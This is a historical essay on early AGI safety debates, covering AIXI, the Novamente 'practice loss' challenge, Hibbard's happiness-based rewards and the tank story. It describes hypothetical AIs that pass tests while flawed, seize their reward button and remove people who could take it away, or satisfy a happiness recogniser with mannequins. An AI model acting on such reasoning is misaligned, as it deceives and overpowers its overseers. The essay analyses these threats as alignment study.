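A simple example, with invented figures that come from neither man, shows how much depends on whether tests reveal flaws. Suppose builders start with even odds that their AI is sound, and it passes 100 tests in a row.

If a flawed AI would pass every test that a sound one passes, passing the tests does not change the chance that the AI is sound. Builders who put that chance at 50% before the tests should still put it at 50% afterward, even if they are pleased with the results.

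If each test has a 5% chance of revealing a flaw, and the tests are independent, a flawed AI has a 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, chance of passing all 100. The probability that an AI that passes them all is sound is then 1 / (1 + 0.95^100), or about 99.4%.

Goertzel's method fails in the first case and works well in the second. The builders may also face a mixture of the two. Suppose that one possible flaw in ten is silent and the other nine each have the 5% chance of showing. After 100 clean tests, the builders' confidence reaches about 90.5%. After a million, it is still only about 90.9%, because the tests have ruled out the visible flaws but can't detect the silent ones. To become more confident, the builders need a different kind of test or a good reason to believe that silent flaws are rarer than one in ten.

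Such a reason requires some understanding of how AGIs go wrong, and Yudkowsky had the stronger argument on this point. But experiments can supply part of that understanding. Builders could plant known flaws in weak AIs and measure how many their tests catch, rather than guess. However, they could plant only flaws they had thought of, and a flaw that shows in a weak AI might not show in a stronger one that knows what its teachers want to see.

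The tests may not be independent either. If the same teachers ask similar questions while the AI is still under their control, 100 tests may provide little more evidence than one, because the selfish AI would pass them all for the same reason.

### AIXI, an agent defined by one formula

Yudkowsky was tired of arguing about designs that did not exist yet. He complained that whenever he pointed out a flaw in someone's informal theory, they could say their system would have some feature to deal with it. He thought Hibbard had done this by mentioning credit assignment. He chose AIXI as his example because he wanted one that left no room for additions.

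AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner by Marcus Hutter, then a researcher at IDSIA, an AI institute in Switzerland. Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, published a technical report on the theory that he had dated 17 January 2003, around the time of the argument on the AGI list. AIXI deals with its surroundings in steps. At step k it takes an action a, and receives an observation o and a reward r, which is a number. It must choose its actions so as to collect as much reward as possible by some final step m. In a common notation, it chooses this action:

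$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

1. AIXI treats the world as a computer program that it cannot see. It considers every program q that a general-purpose computer U could run and that fits everything it has observed so far.
2. It gives each program a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit explanation counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one.
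3. It uses these weights to predict what would follow from each possible action, and adds up the rewards from now until step m. It assumes that it will also choose the best action at every later step.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected total.

No real machine can run AIXI, because the calculation covers infinitely many programs and some of them never finish. Hutter also defined AIXItl, which considers only programs up to a length l and limits each one's running time to t. Goertzel explained this version to the AGI list in a November 2002 message, preserved in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. He wrote that AIXItl is provably as intelligent as any other program within its length limit, up to certain constant factors. But the constants may be enormous, because AIXItl has to try every other program before choosing the best. He concluded that the work was more exciting in theory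 than in practice.

Goertzel already knew what AIXI was when Yudkowsky brought it up, and had considered whether anyone could build it, but he hadn't considered what it would do to its builders.

### How a well-trained AIXI turns on its teachers

Suppose teachers control AIXI's reward with a button and press it when AIXI treats people well. The formula contains only r, the reward AIXI receives, and nothing about people, and AIXI acts to make the total reward as high as possible. In October 2004 a correspondent complained to Yudkowsky that someone could define an AI's goal carelessly, and that this problem went back to AIXI. Yudkowsky replied that this was the entire problem of Friendly AI in a nutshell.

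Another invented example shows when training would fail. Each step can bring a reward between 0 and 1, and the teachers give an average of 0.9 for good behaviour. With 1,000 steps left, AIXI can expect a total of 900 if it continues to behave. If it tries to seize the button instead, it gets 1 at every step if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. With a 50% chance of success, trying is worth 500, so AIXI behaves. With a 95% chance, trying is worth 950, so AIXI tries. Its behaviour changes when the chance passes 90%, even though its goals are the same and every lesson before that point would have gone well.

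AIXI never becomes a better thinker, because Hutter's definition gives it unlimited computing power from the start. But it begins ignorant and learns about its surroundings, including the button and the people who hold it. It stops behaving well because of what it learns or because it gets a new opportunity. AIXI also doesn't rewrite its goals, so Goertzel's worry about values drifting during self-modification doesn't apply. The danger is that its goal is wrong from the start and never changes.

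Hutter did not always think this was likely. He once wrote that AIXI would probably resist tampering with its own reward, much as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences. He did expect that any intelligence superior to humans could manipulate or threaten its teachers, but he thought this was a general problem, not one specific to AIXI. The comparison with drugs is doubtful. Drugs damage the person who takes them, but an AI that controls its own reward has a strong reason to keep itself working so that it can continue collecting the reward, and a reason to remove anybody who might take that control away.

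Hutter later helped make the case for the danger in Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), which reviewed the arguments that agents like AIXI would seek arbitrary power, including power over humans, to intervene in how they receive their reward. Yudkowsky's claim that ordinary reward training would be deadly in AIXI has therefore held up well as an argument about that formal system, though nobody can test it on a working version.

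### The practice loss

Yudkowsky asked Goertzel whether he would count it as a "practice loss" if Yudkowsky could show that Goertzel's strategy would wipe out humanity when applied to AIXI, and Goertzel had not spotted this himself. Yudkowsky said that he had suffered one himself and had changed his behaviour because of it. He wanted Goertzel to admit that his current approach to AI morality was not adequate for building an AI beyond human level, and that he was not ready to try *yet*, though he did not ask him to stop work on Novamente.

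Goertzel did not accept the terms. He argued that what he noticed about AIXI in a few spare moments was little evidence of what his whole team would notice about Novamente, a system they understood far more deeply and worked on much of the time. He said he had not thought very hard about AIXI or its implications, and was typing at about 90 words a minute between more urgent jobs. In half an hour he had to leave for a meeting about possible funding for Novamente, then finish a paper on using Novamente to study how genes regulate one another. He spent 30% of his time on pure AGI work and hoped to raise that to 80% in a couple of years.

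Yudkowsky sympathised up to a point, but wrote that being tired and overworked does not exempt researchers from the consequences of their mistakes. He thought "I was feeling really tired that day" was one of the likelier epitaphs for the human species. If Goertzel had no time to think about the problem, Yudkowsky argued, that was further evidence that Goertzel wasn't ready.

Goertzel was right that a hurried answer to a puzzle is poor evidence of what a team can do over several years. Yudkowsky went too far when he said that anyone who could not spot the deadly structure in AIXI did not know how to create safe structure in Novamente. People who miss a fault in mathematics often recognise the same fault in a machine they have built. But Goertzel was wrong to discount the test's result for lack of time, which was a reason to postpone the test.

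The comparison was also closer than Goertzel allowed. Novamente's PleasureNode gave its teachers much the same kind of control as the button gives AIXI's. He could have argued that Novamente would come to value people for their own sake and that AIXI never could. That would have been a real difference, but he would have had to explain which part of Novamente's design produced it. The challenge was useful mainly because it called for such an explanation.

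Admitting to a practice loss would also have been awkward for someone on his way to a funding meeting. Yudkowsky's later essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* describes an attitude among people working on AGI that gave anyone without code, or at least a company about to write some, no obvious reason to attend their conferences. In his account, there was also no respectable way to say that you were still working out how to build AGI safely. This may help explain why builders seldom say they are not ready, though it has no bearing on whether Goertzel's reasons were good.

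### Prisoners, mirrors and an unpublished theory

Yudkowsky's second claim about AIXI, which had nothing to do with morality, was that there were physically possible problems that humans could easily solve for full reward but that AIXI could not solve even in principle. Goertzel replied that he did not see this and did not believe it.

Legg guessed that Yudkowsky had Gödel's theorem in mind. Gödel showed that a consistent system of arithmetic contains a true statement that it cannot prove, so perhaps humans could recognise such truths and AIXItl could not. Yudkowsky rejected this. He said that nobody has proved that mathematics is consistent. People believe it is because they have not yet met a contradiction, and he argued that AIXItl could draw the same conclusion from the same evidence. He expected AIXItl to beat humans easily in a contest to spot Gödel's statements.

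Yudkowsky's own example was a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore brings more points whatever the other player does. But if the other player is an exact copy in exactly the same position, both will make the same choice, so the only possible results are 3 points each or 1 each. A player who recognises this can cooperate and get 3. Yudkowsky argued that AIXI would fail to recognise it and would defect.

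This happens because AIXI models the world as separate from itself. The LessWrong Wiki's *The Problem with AIXI* describes a barrier between the agent and the programs it considers, which only observations and actions can cross. AIXI can consider programs that describe its opponent, but those programs do not include AIXI itself, so it treats its own next move as unconnected to its copy's. A real AIXItl would have the same limitation, even though it would be a physical object in the world it was trying to predict.

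Years later, readers looking for Yudkowsky's critique of AIXI were still pointing one another to this argument. It concerns whether AIXI is clever enough, whereas the practice loss concerned whether training would make it safe. Yudkowsky wanted the argument to serve as evidence of his expertise. He said he had seen the flaw at once because of a theory about what he called Golden correlations, which he had explained to only two other people. Goertzel could check the example but not the theory. Yudkowsky argued that if an expert's checkable claims turn out to be right, it may be rational to give some credit to claims the expert has no time to explain.

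Yudkowsky most wanted Goertzel to accept that AI morality has "no significant probability of going right by accident". Goertzel agreed that the problem was deep and far from obvious, and said Yudkowsky had done a great job of demonstrating this. But he did not agree that Yudkowsky's published work showed that accidental success was so unlikely. Yudkowsky conceded that it did not. His conclusion came from a theory he had not written down, which he described as "too simple to be explained in anything shorter than a book".

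In outline, he argued that morality as humans understand it contains a large amount of specific information, which he called a critical string. He thought the string was too long to arise by chance, so an AI could acquire it only from existing humans or from a re-creation of human evolution too exact for anyone to carry out. An AI that merely let humans survive for another billion years, regretting how they had designed it, would need a shorter string. But that string would still be too long to arise by chance, and the AI's makers would need just as much theory.

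A correct example about AIXI is evidence that Yudkowsky understood how agents make decisions. It is much weaker evidence that he understood how much information human morality contains, or how hard that information is to pass on. An outsider could count the example in favor of his views on morality only after seeing how a single theory led to both, and Yudkowsky had not published that reasoning.

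Yudkowsky's outline also leaves room for Goertzel's plan, because it allows an AI to acquire the string from existing humans, which is what a teacher tries to bring about. The argument rules out an AGI that becomes moral with no help, but Goertzel was not counting on that. To rule out teaching, Yudkowsky also had to claim that teachers without a theory would pass on something else without noticing. He had an example of this kind of silent failure but no estimate of how likely it was.

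Goertzel also relied on knowledge that other people on the list could not examine when he said that his team understood Novamente far more deeply than he understood AIXI. Yudkowsky called his own unpublished theory the counterpart of Goertzel's unspoken intuitions. But Yudkowsky was asking for more trust, since he wanted Goertzel to change his plans because of that theory.

Yudkowsky did not develop the theory into the finished body of work that his messages might have led a reader to expect. He later wrote on his website that the aim of his "mid-range long-term research program" was a formal account of how a mind could precisely modify itself, including the part that does the modifying. He also declared everything he had written in 2002 or earlier, which includes *Creating Friendly AI*, completely obsolete. This supports Goertzel's decision not to accept the conclusion on trust, though it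 does not show that the private theory of 2003 was wrong.

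## Hibbard's machines rewarded by human happiness, and the 2003 debate

While Yudkowsky's theory of morality was still unwritten, Bill Hibbard had already published a definite answer to what an AI should value. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a column for the magazine of the computer graphics society SIGGRAPH, proposed that machines should learn to recognise human happiness and then use it as the reward for everything else they learned. The column condensed a draft of a book with the same title, which SSEC, his research centre, lists under 2002. Hibbard expected intelligent machines within about 100 years and thought the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast of about 30 years was too optimistic.

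### Building the reward

Hibbard feared what a machine could do once it knew billions of people. In his 2002 conference paper *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, he wrote that humans can know only about 200 others well. A machine running services across the Internet could follow the relationships of a whole society and manipulate them in ways nobody would understand. He did not think laws like Isaac Asimov's fictional ones, which forbid robots to harm people, would restrain it, and he pictured "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Laws are ambiguous, he argued, so somebody has to decide how they apply. If the machines decide, the laws protect nobody, and if humans decide, the cases will be too complex for them to handle.

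He wanted to choose the machine's rewards instead, and described how to build them:

1. Train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language.
2. Hard-wire the result into a more complex machine as its innate values, so that happy people reinforce its behaviour and unhappy people discourage it.
3. Have this machine learn to predict future human happiness, and use the predictions as values too, perhaps along with predictions of people's health and wealth.

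Hibbard had already noticed that a machine rewarded for maximising average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die. He wanted the machine to be more like a mother, who values each of her children and gives most attention to the one who needs it, though he offered no formula for this. He also ruled out innate values that served the machine's own interests. It might come to value its own accuracy, because better predictions would help it make people happy, but he considered this safe because human interests would still come first. That depends on the reward being sound, since a machine with a faulty reward has just as much reason to improve and protect itself.

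The machines would learn nearly everything else from experience. Humans would teach the first machines most of what they knew, and the machines would be good students because they wanted their teachers to be happy. They would also have to learn how to balance one person's happiness against another's, so Hibbard wanted sane teachers with good will toward other people. In May 2003 he added that the public should monitor these teachers, who should pass the same kind of screening as people who control major weapons. He compared the machine to a baby that first loves its mother for warmth, milk, smiles and touch. As the baby learns more about her, these simple values become connected to a much richer set.

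In Hibbard's design, the programmers would link human happiness to reward before the machine's lessons began, whereas Goertzel had left this to the teachers. The machine would then learn its knowledge and derived values from experience. But the programmers would have to make it recognise happiness correctly before they had a mind of this kind to study.

In December 2002 Yudkowsky had asked Hibbard how the design would recover if the programmers' philosophy was wrong and happiness turned out not to be what people really wanted. Hibbard expected the machine's values to evolve along with human values. This would help if people began to find different things satisfying, because the machine would see them smile at different things, but not if they decided that some things mattered more than being happy.

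### Hibbard's critique of the Institute

On 9 May 2003 Hibbard posted a critique of the Institute's guidelines and of *Creating Friendly AI* to both mailing lists. His main complaint was that Yudkowsky had ignored politics. Yudkowsky had predicted that any rules Congress adopted would be unworkable. He relied on the most advanced projects attracting the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle Friendliness well. Hibbard expected corporations and governments to be in charge, not researchers, because they would own the $5 billion computers that ran the most powerful AIs, while researchers had $5,000 ones on their desks. He expected these owners to choose the AIs' values to suit themselves. He thought only a strong public movement, backed by an agency that monitored AI development, could force them to protect everyone.

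Yudkowsky replied the next day that few people want to destroy the world on purpose, and that the danger was someone doing it by accident. He argued that an organisation that tried to build an AI to serve its own power would fail because it would not know how to give an AI its chosen values. He described people who competed to choose those values as "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He worried about large computers because someone might use them to produce an AI by brute force, without understanding it.

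This is a good reason to worry about well-meaning builders, but it doesn't remove the worry about selfish ones. Yudkowsky argued that anyone who could build a Friendly AI would understand the Prisoner's Dilemma deeply enough to find a way to cooperate in almost any real situation. But people can understand cooperation perfectly and still prefer to win. In his own example from earlier that year, a selfish AI cooperated only as long as it benefited from it.

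Yudkowsky also listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's politics required, and rejected all of them. Hibbard answered them on 11 May.

| Assumption Yudkowsky attributed to Hibbard | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals. | He had never said "short-term". Intelligence includes understanding long-term effects. |
| An AI's power is proportional to its computing resources, and everyone has much the same theory. | Power depends on algorithms as well as computers, and powerful organisations will obtain the algorithms. |
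| There will be no seed AI, hard takeoff or "first" AI. | He asked where this had come from, since his book discussed the training and evolution of AIs. |
| AI morality is easy, and anyone can make an AI that does anything. | He had never said that building safe AI was easy. |
| Government workers can look at a design and tell whether it is safe. | The public already expects them to do this for nuclear power. |
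| AIs will have values that officials can understand and that society has reason to fight over. | An AI built for profit may empower its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory may kill many people. |

The answer about takeoff did not address the question, because a book can discuss the training of young AIs at length without establishing how long they stay young.

Hibbard's second complaint was that the guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without rigorous definitions, which left wealthy organisations free to define them as they liked. Yudkowsky agreed that *Creating Friendly AI* was "confessedly incomplete". He wrote that a finished theory would refer only to things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how to perform. He found it alarming that he did not have one yet. But he saw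 no chance of forcing Friendly AI on builders who opposed it, since he would be astonished if he could get the method across even to people who cooperated wholeheartedly. He was probably right that better definitions would not stop a hostile builder, but a cooperative one would still need them to know what to build.

Hibbard's critique was strongest on what an AI should value before it matured. Yudkowsky's full definition of Friendliness required the AI to distinguish what all humans share, what varies among them by degree, and what belongs to individual personality. Hibbard pointed out that only a superintelligence could do this, and that Yudkowsky had left the programmers to choose the values that would guide its learning until then. Yudkowsky replied that a young AI should not meddle in the real world at all. If it had to act, it might as well do what the programmer said, perhaps while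 keeping a veto. He conceded that the theory would not be finished until it specified how to teach the AI, and by his own account the Institute did not yet have a plan for that. Hibbard agreed about restricting young AIs, but noted that Yudkowsky's AI would need access to large numbers of people to learn what humans have in common.

Finally, Hibbard argued that Yudkowsky's model of intelligence relied too heavily on Bayesian reasoning, in which a mind adjusts the probability of each hypothesis as evidence comes in. He thought intelligence also required sensory experience and reinforcement learning. Yudkowsky took him to be proposing non-Bayesian reasoning, which he compared to a perpetual motion machine, and said that reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning. Hibbard denied proposing non-Bayesian reasoning. He said his real objection was that Yudkowsky's theory of Friendliness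 included things that any intelligent mind would do anyway. His example was causal validity semantics. He thought any sufficiently intelligent mind would examine the causes of its own creation, because its model of the world would include them.

He was right about the modelling, since an intelligent AI will probably find out if one of its goals came from a typing error. But it can still keep the goal, because the discovery gives it a reason to change only if it already wants to follow its programmer's intention. A theory of intelligence doesn't explain where that desire comes from, and Yudkowsky had proposed causal validity semantics to supply it.

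### Values derived from other values

Hibbard believed that builders should make an AI's learning and reasoning accurate and, beyond that, make it safe through its values. He thought the Institute was trying to control the AI's thoughts, which he considered the wrong way to make it safe and impossible in a real mind.

Durant Schoon, defending the Institute's approach on the lists, replied on 14 May with the phrase "Value Hackers". He argued that an AI could reconstruct corrupted values if it understood where they came from, but not if they were simply fixed. A seed AI would also have to choose values for its successors, since it would eventually become the best available designer of AIs. Schoon asked why Hibbard's simple values should develop into richer ones, and what would make them do so in the right way and for the right reasons. He suggested that an AI that followed the letter of its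 values without understanding their purpose might invade everyone's body with tiny "bliss-bots" that altered their brain chemistry.

Hibbard answered two days later that values can only be derived from other values. An AI can examine the history and consequences of a value, but it needs a standard to judge whether the value is good, and that standard is itself a value. He therefore thought that the Institute was still choosing base values when it asked its AI to work out good ones, but was leaving the choice vague, and that powerful people would exploit the vagueness.

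This is a strong argument against an AI that derives its values from nothing, but Yudkowsky's AI was meant to start by treating its programmers' statements as evidence about Friendliness. Hibbard could still ask what made something count as evidence, and Yudkowsky had no precise answer. Both designs need a starting point. Hibbard's was something a machine could measure, which made it clear but hard to correct if the measurement was wrong. Nobody could yet say exactly what Yudkowsky's starting point was, though it left room for correction.

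Hibbard's principle also creates a problem for his own account of the baby. He told Schoon that developing richer values was the same thing as creating subgoals in Yudkowsky's theory. But if love for a mother were only a subgoal of getting milk and warmth, a child would stop loving her after finding a better source of them. Children usually go on loving their mothers long after they can feed themselves, so either human love is not a subgoal or it rests on more innate values than Hibbard listed. He needed to explain how his machine would acquire an attachment that outlasts its original reward. If it acquired only subgoals, it would care about people's families and friendships only as long as these were the best way to produce signs of happiness.

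Hibbard admitted to Schoon that an AI might design successors with slightly different values, and that nobody could guarantee those values would always favour humans. He proposed keeping people "in the loop". He argued that as long as an AI's reward depended on human happiness, it would have no motive to build a successor that ignored humans, and people could keep reinforcing whatever served their interests.

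### Goertzel on the speed of takeoff

On 23 May Goertzel suggested that the disagreement was mainly about how fast AI would arrive. He said some people thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely, through a radical insight in AI design and a lucky run of self-improvement, while others expected a gradual approach to true AI. A soft takeoff would leave time for safeguards such as regulation and careful peer review, which he thought Hibbard was exploring. Much of what the Institute said was more relevant to a hard takeoff. Goertzel himself expected something "semi-hard", which he did not find very reassuring.

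Hibbard accepted the division in a long message on 26 May. He expected intelligence eventually to rise very quickly to very high levels, which he called the singularity, but only years or even decades after the first intelligent machines. Those machines might themselves be decades away. He thought nobody was making real progress on the grounding problem, the problem of connecting words to experience. A machine cannot reason intelligently about horses, for instance, unless it connects the word to their sight, sound, smell and feel. He believed solving this would take much faster computers. The machine would then need time to mature, because good judgement comes from experience. Humans need decades, and a superintelligence might learn faster but also have more to learn.

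Hibbard's slow timetable supports the claim that people will have time to act, but gives much less support to the claim that they will know what to correct, because several decades of supervision would not expose a silent failure. He also expected supervision to end. Three days later he wrote that governments would have to enforce the rules only until the singularity, when the problem would pass to the "hopefully safe" AIs themselves. So he too expected a point after which humans could no longer repair a mistake. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about how far off it was and who should be in charge until then.

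### One enforceable regulation

Hibbard saw three possible policies: prohibit AI, leave it unregulated, or regulate it. He thought prohibition would fail because people wanted the wealth that AI would bring, and he put the probability of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1. He did not want to restrict research yet, since no project was anywhere near real intelligence. He answered the objection that officials could not understand the designs by saying that governments had employed the scientists of the Manhattan Project, and that designers would have to prove their systems safe. Outlaw projects might ignore the rules, but they would have to hide their computers and staff, while a government project could draw on vast resources.

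Yudkowsky then challenged Hibbard to name one specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe singularity if a government tried to enforce it. Yudkowsky said no previous supporter of AI regulation had been able to do this. Hibbard admitted he had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement, but he supplied a draft on 29 May.

It covered any artefact that could learn, meaning that its responses to inputs changed over time, and could perform at least N mathematical operations per second. Such a machine could have only one initial reinforcement value, human happiness, as measured by an algorithm that behaviour experts had trained to recognise it in faces, voices and body language. Hibbard guessed that N might be 10^15, which was 25 times the speed of the supercomputer he gave as an example of the kind of facility where machine intelligence would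 probably first appear. Harmless learning programs that needed more computing power could apply for exemptions.

Under Hibbard's strict enforcement scheme, only a government project could build learning machines above the limit. Manufacturers would put a detector in every chip faster than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of N, and the chip would stop working if the detector sensed a large, tightly connected cluster without an inspection certificate. Police would recruit informers among AI designers, and treaties would set up inspections like those for nuclear material. A looser scheme would license private projects and place inspectors in their design teams.

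Hibbard listed several events that could defeat the plan, including Novamente reaching human-level intelligence with only 10^11 operations per second, a ten-thousandth of his limit. Any fixed threshold has this serious weakness, because better algorithms let smaller computers do the same work. The draft also did not say how to combine the happiness of different people, even though he had warned in 2001 against maximising the average. He expected a real regulation to be much longer than the draft.

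Still, he had met a good part of the challenge. Officials can count fast chips and inspect large computing centres without a complete theory of intelligence, and these measures might slow a dangerous project. The requirement that every powerful learning machine have the same reward is much riskier, because if that reward is faulty, every builder who obeys the law will repeat the fault.

Yudkowsky replied less than two hours later that democracy conferred only an illusion of infallibility, and that Congress was dangerous because it could not understand how little it knew. He said Hibbard had just demonstrated one of the fatal errors this would lead to. On 21 May another SL4 member, Samantha Atkins, had argued that most Americans did not deserve Hibbard's faith because they believed in demons and could not find Iraq on a map. Hibbard saw this as contempt for ordinary people, and it reminded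 him of debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

Both sides' reasons for distrust can be valid at the same time. An elected government may have the right to decide what AIs are for and still choose a design that fails, while a small group may understand the design better but leave outsiders no way to object to its choices.

### Drugs, mannequins and long-term prediction

Yudkowsky thought the fatal error was the reward itself. He wrote that a drug he called euphoride would satisfy a recogniser of happy faces, voices and bodies, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The reward would appear to work as long as the AI could not replace humans with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight if it tried. He had described this kind of silent failure to Goertzel, and here he applied it to Hibbard's design.

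Hibbard replied on 30 May that only an unintelligent machine would behave like this, reacting to whatever satisfied its values at that moment. An intelligent one, he argued, would predict the long-term effects of its actions. Its model of the world would connect happiness with a loving family, food, shelter, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He had given Schoon a similar answer about the bliss-bots, saying that brain chemicals make people happy only in the short term.

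This answer depends on solving the temporal credit assignment problem, which is to work out which earlier actions caused a later reward or punishment. A chess player who loses on move 40 may have made the decisive mistake on move 12. Animal brains have a mechanism that solves the problem when the delay is short and predictable. In his 2002 paper, Hibbard suggested that consciousness extends this mechanism by acting as a simulator. A mind can imagine events that are months apart in quick succession, so the brain can learn from them as if the delay were short. He thought intelligent machines would use a simulator in the same way to balance people's immediate pleasure against their long-term happiness.

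In an invented example, a recogniser scores a person's happiness from 0 to 10 each day, and a machine tries to maximise the total over 100 days. An ordinary drug scores 10 on the first day and 2 on each of the other 99, for a total of 208. Helping the person to find friends and a good job scores 4 a day for ten days and 7 a day for the next 90, for a total of 670. A machine that looked only at the first day would choose the drug, while one that predicted all 100 days would choose the friends and the job, as Hibbard said it would.

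Now add a mannequin that the recogniser scores at 10 every day. It brings in 1,000, and the machine with the longer view chooses the mannequin. So would a machine offered a drug whose effects never wore off. In symbols, the machine looks for the plan π with the highest value of

$$E\left[\sum_{t} R(o_t)\,\middle|\,\pi\right]$$

where o_t is what it observes at time t, R is the recogniser's score, and E is the average over everything it thinks might happen. Solving the credit assignment problem makes the machine better at estimating this total. It does not turn R into a measure of real happiness. The machine may understand perfectly well that a mannequin feels nothing, but this makes no difference to its choice unless R also depends on it.

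Better prediction could make the fault harder to find, since only a clumsy machine would try to replace people too early, which would warn its makers. Keeping humans in the loop would not protect them either. Hibbard had said that the machine would have no motive to leave people out, but it would have one because the mannequins score higher than people do.

Yudkowsky had tried to preempt this reply months before. In December 2002, Hibbard had suggested that Yudkowsky was imagining a crude reinforcement learner with no simulation of the world. Yudkowsky answered that he was already assuming a full simulation, good enough to assign credit and imagine new kinds of action, and that he did not see how it changed anything. Hibbard's reply in May again treated the objection as being about a machine without foresight.

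Hibbard also offered himself as a counterexample. He loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, a simple value tied to experience, and had never thought of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording. But the example suggests that he valued more than the sound, since otherwise the recording would have been enough. Yudkowsky had argued in December that human altruism came from specific pressures in our evolutionary past, which an AI would not share. He argued that an AI's makers would have to transfer the complexity of human altruism to it, because reinforcement alone would not produce it.

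Hibbard made a better argument in the same message, that Yudkowsky's objection would apply to any grounded definition of values, meaning any that connects a value to something the machine can observe. A designer could add tests for heartbeats, brain activity or honest answers to questions, and a sufficiently capable machine might find a way to satisfy those too. He thought that the Institute escaped the objection only by leaving its own supergoal undefined, and that this gave dishonest builders a loophole. When Yudkowsky wrote that he would prohibit Hibbard's "invariably fatal" design if he believed in passing regulations, Hibbard answered that a ban on reinforcement learning would ensure safety "by eliminating intelligence".

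That doesn't solve the problem with the recogniser, which the two men argued about again in 2006, over smiling faces. But it does show how much Yudkowsky still had to do, since an AI that met the standard he had set on 10 May would also need some way to infer what people value from what it could observe.

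## Hibbard and Yudkowsky on smiling faces, 2005 to 2006

By 2005 Yudkowsky had a more definite answer to what an AI should value, which he called collective (later coherent) extrapolated volition. This is what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. A powerful program without feelings of its own would predict these wishes and, if they converged, make them the goal of a superintelligence. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, called this an improvement because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "good" and "mistaken". He thought his other complaints from 2003 still stood, and he added new ones.

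### Hibbard's critique of collective volition

Hibbard complained again that Yudkowsky was ignoring politics before the singularity. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's starting design. Hibbard took him to mean that good and evil designers were equally likely to produce an unFriendly AI, and that the only safe course was for the Institute to finish first. Hibbard found it hard to imagine the Institute beating Google, IBM, Microsoft, the US Defense Department and the Japanese government. Even if it won, he expected the US government to take over the project and threaten its staff with prison if they carried on. He said this had happened to George Davida, a Wisconsin computer scientist who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977.

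His stronger point was that if the program decided not to create a superintelligence, this would not stop anyone else from creating one by another method. The program might decide this because a prediction of what people would want has to cover many possible futures, and there may be no single set of wishes that fits them all.

Hibbard also asked what would motivate the AI while it was still learning enough to predict humanity's wishes. Yudkowsky seemed to assume that a program could become that capable without anything like reinforcement learning. Hibbard replied that human brains and evolution both depend heavily on it, and that intelligence without it might be too inefficient to be physically possible. These examples show that reinforcement works but don't rule out other methods. Hibbard had still found a real gap, because whichever method the Institute used, its program would need some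 goal while it worked out its final one.

Hibbard's third complaint was that Yudkowsky had confused a theory of intelligence with a theory of Friendliness. Hibbard considered prediction the essence of intelligence, so he thought any intelligent machine would extrapolate its values into the future. He thought that without this confusion, collective volition was similar to his own proposal. The difference was that he wanted people and the superintelligence to keep interacting, while Yudkowsky wanted to calculate a "final" answer beforehand.

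However, predicting what people will feel is different from working out what they would want if they were better informed. A patient who wrongly believes a medicine is poison will be unhappy to receive it, but would ask for it if he knew the truth. An intelligent machine could predict both reactions. Its goal determines which one it acts on, so that choice does belong in a theory of Friendliness.

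Hibbard also cited Gödel's theorem against the Institute's plan to prove that an AI's main goal would never change. But the theorem doesn't establish that the statement the Institute needed to prove is unprovable.

Finally, Hibbard noticed an inconsistency. Yudkowsky had derided proposals like Hibbard's by describing a system that tiles the universe with little smiley faces, but elsewhere in the same document he described his own system recognising human screams. Hibbard asked how that system could recognise emotions reliably if other systems could not. Six months later, Yudkowsky used the smiley faces again in a draft book chapter, this time citing Hibbard.

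### The tank story

Yudkowsky wrote the chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom was editing. He circulated the draft in 2006 as the new standard introduction to Friendly AI, replacing *Creating Friendly AI*. The chapter came out two years later as *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008). In section 6.2 he quoted the passage from Hibbard's 2001 column about hard-wiring a machine to value human happiness, then told a story about the US Army.

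The Army wanted to detect camouflaged tanks with a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units. Researchers took 200 photographs, 100 of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained the network on half of each group and tested it on the rest, and it classified every test photograph correctly. But in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

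A network that had only memorised its training photographs would have had to guess at the other 100, with about one chance in 10^30 of getting them all right. The researchers' test therefore showed that the network had learned a real pattern, but not which one, because tanks and clouds also coincided in the test photographs.

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, a later version of the argument, Yudkowsky (2012) warned that the story might be apocryphal because he could not find a first-hand report. Fraser (1998), one of the retellings he pointed to, includes a similar warning. The computer scientist Ed Fredkin later claimed, in an email quoted in *Machine learning and unintended consequences*, that the story came from a comment he had made about someone else's experiment. By his account, about half a century earlier he had heard a speaker in Los Angeles describe a network that detected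 tanks. He remarked from the audience that the picture with tanks obviously came from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy one, and guessed that the network had learned this difference.

Yudkowsky used the story to illustrate a general problem, so it didn't matter whether it had happened. He asked whether a network trained on smiling people would also classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. If so, and if a superintelligence took its values from that network, he suggested that the galaxy might end up tiled with molecule-sized smiley faces. This was the mannequin argument of 2003 with a substitute for people that was smaller and easier to make.

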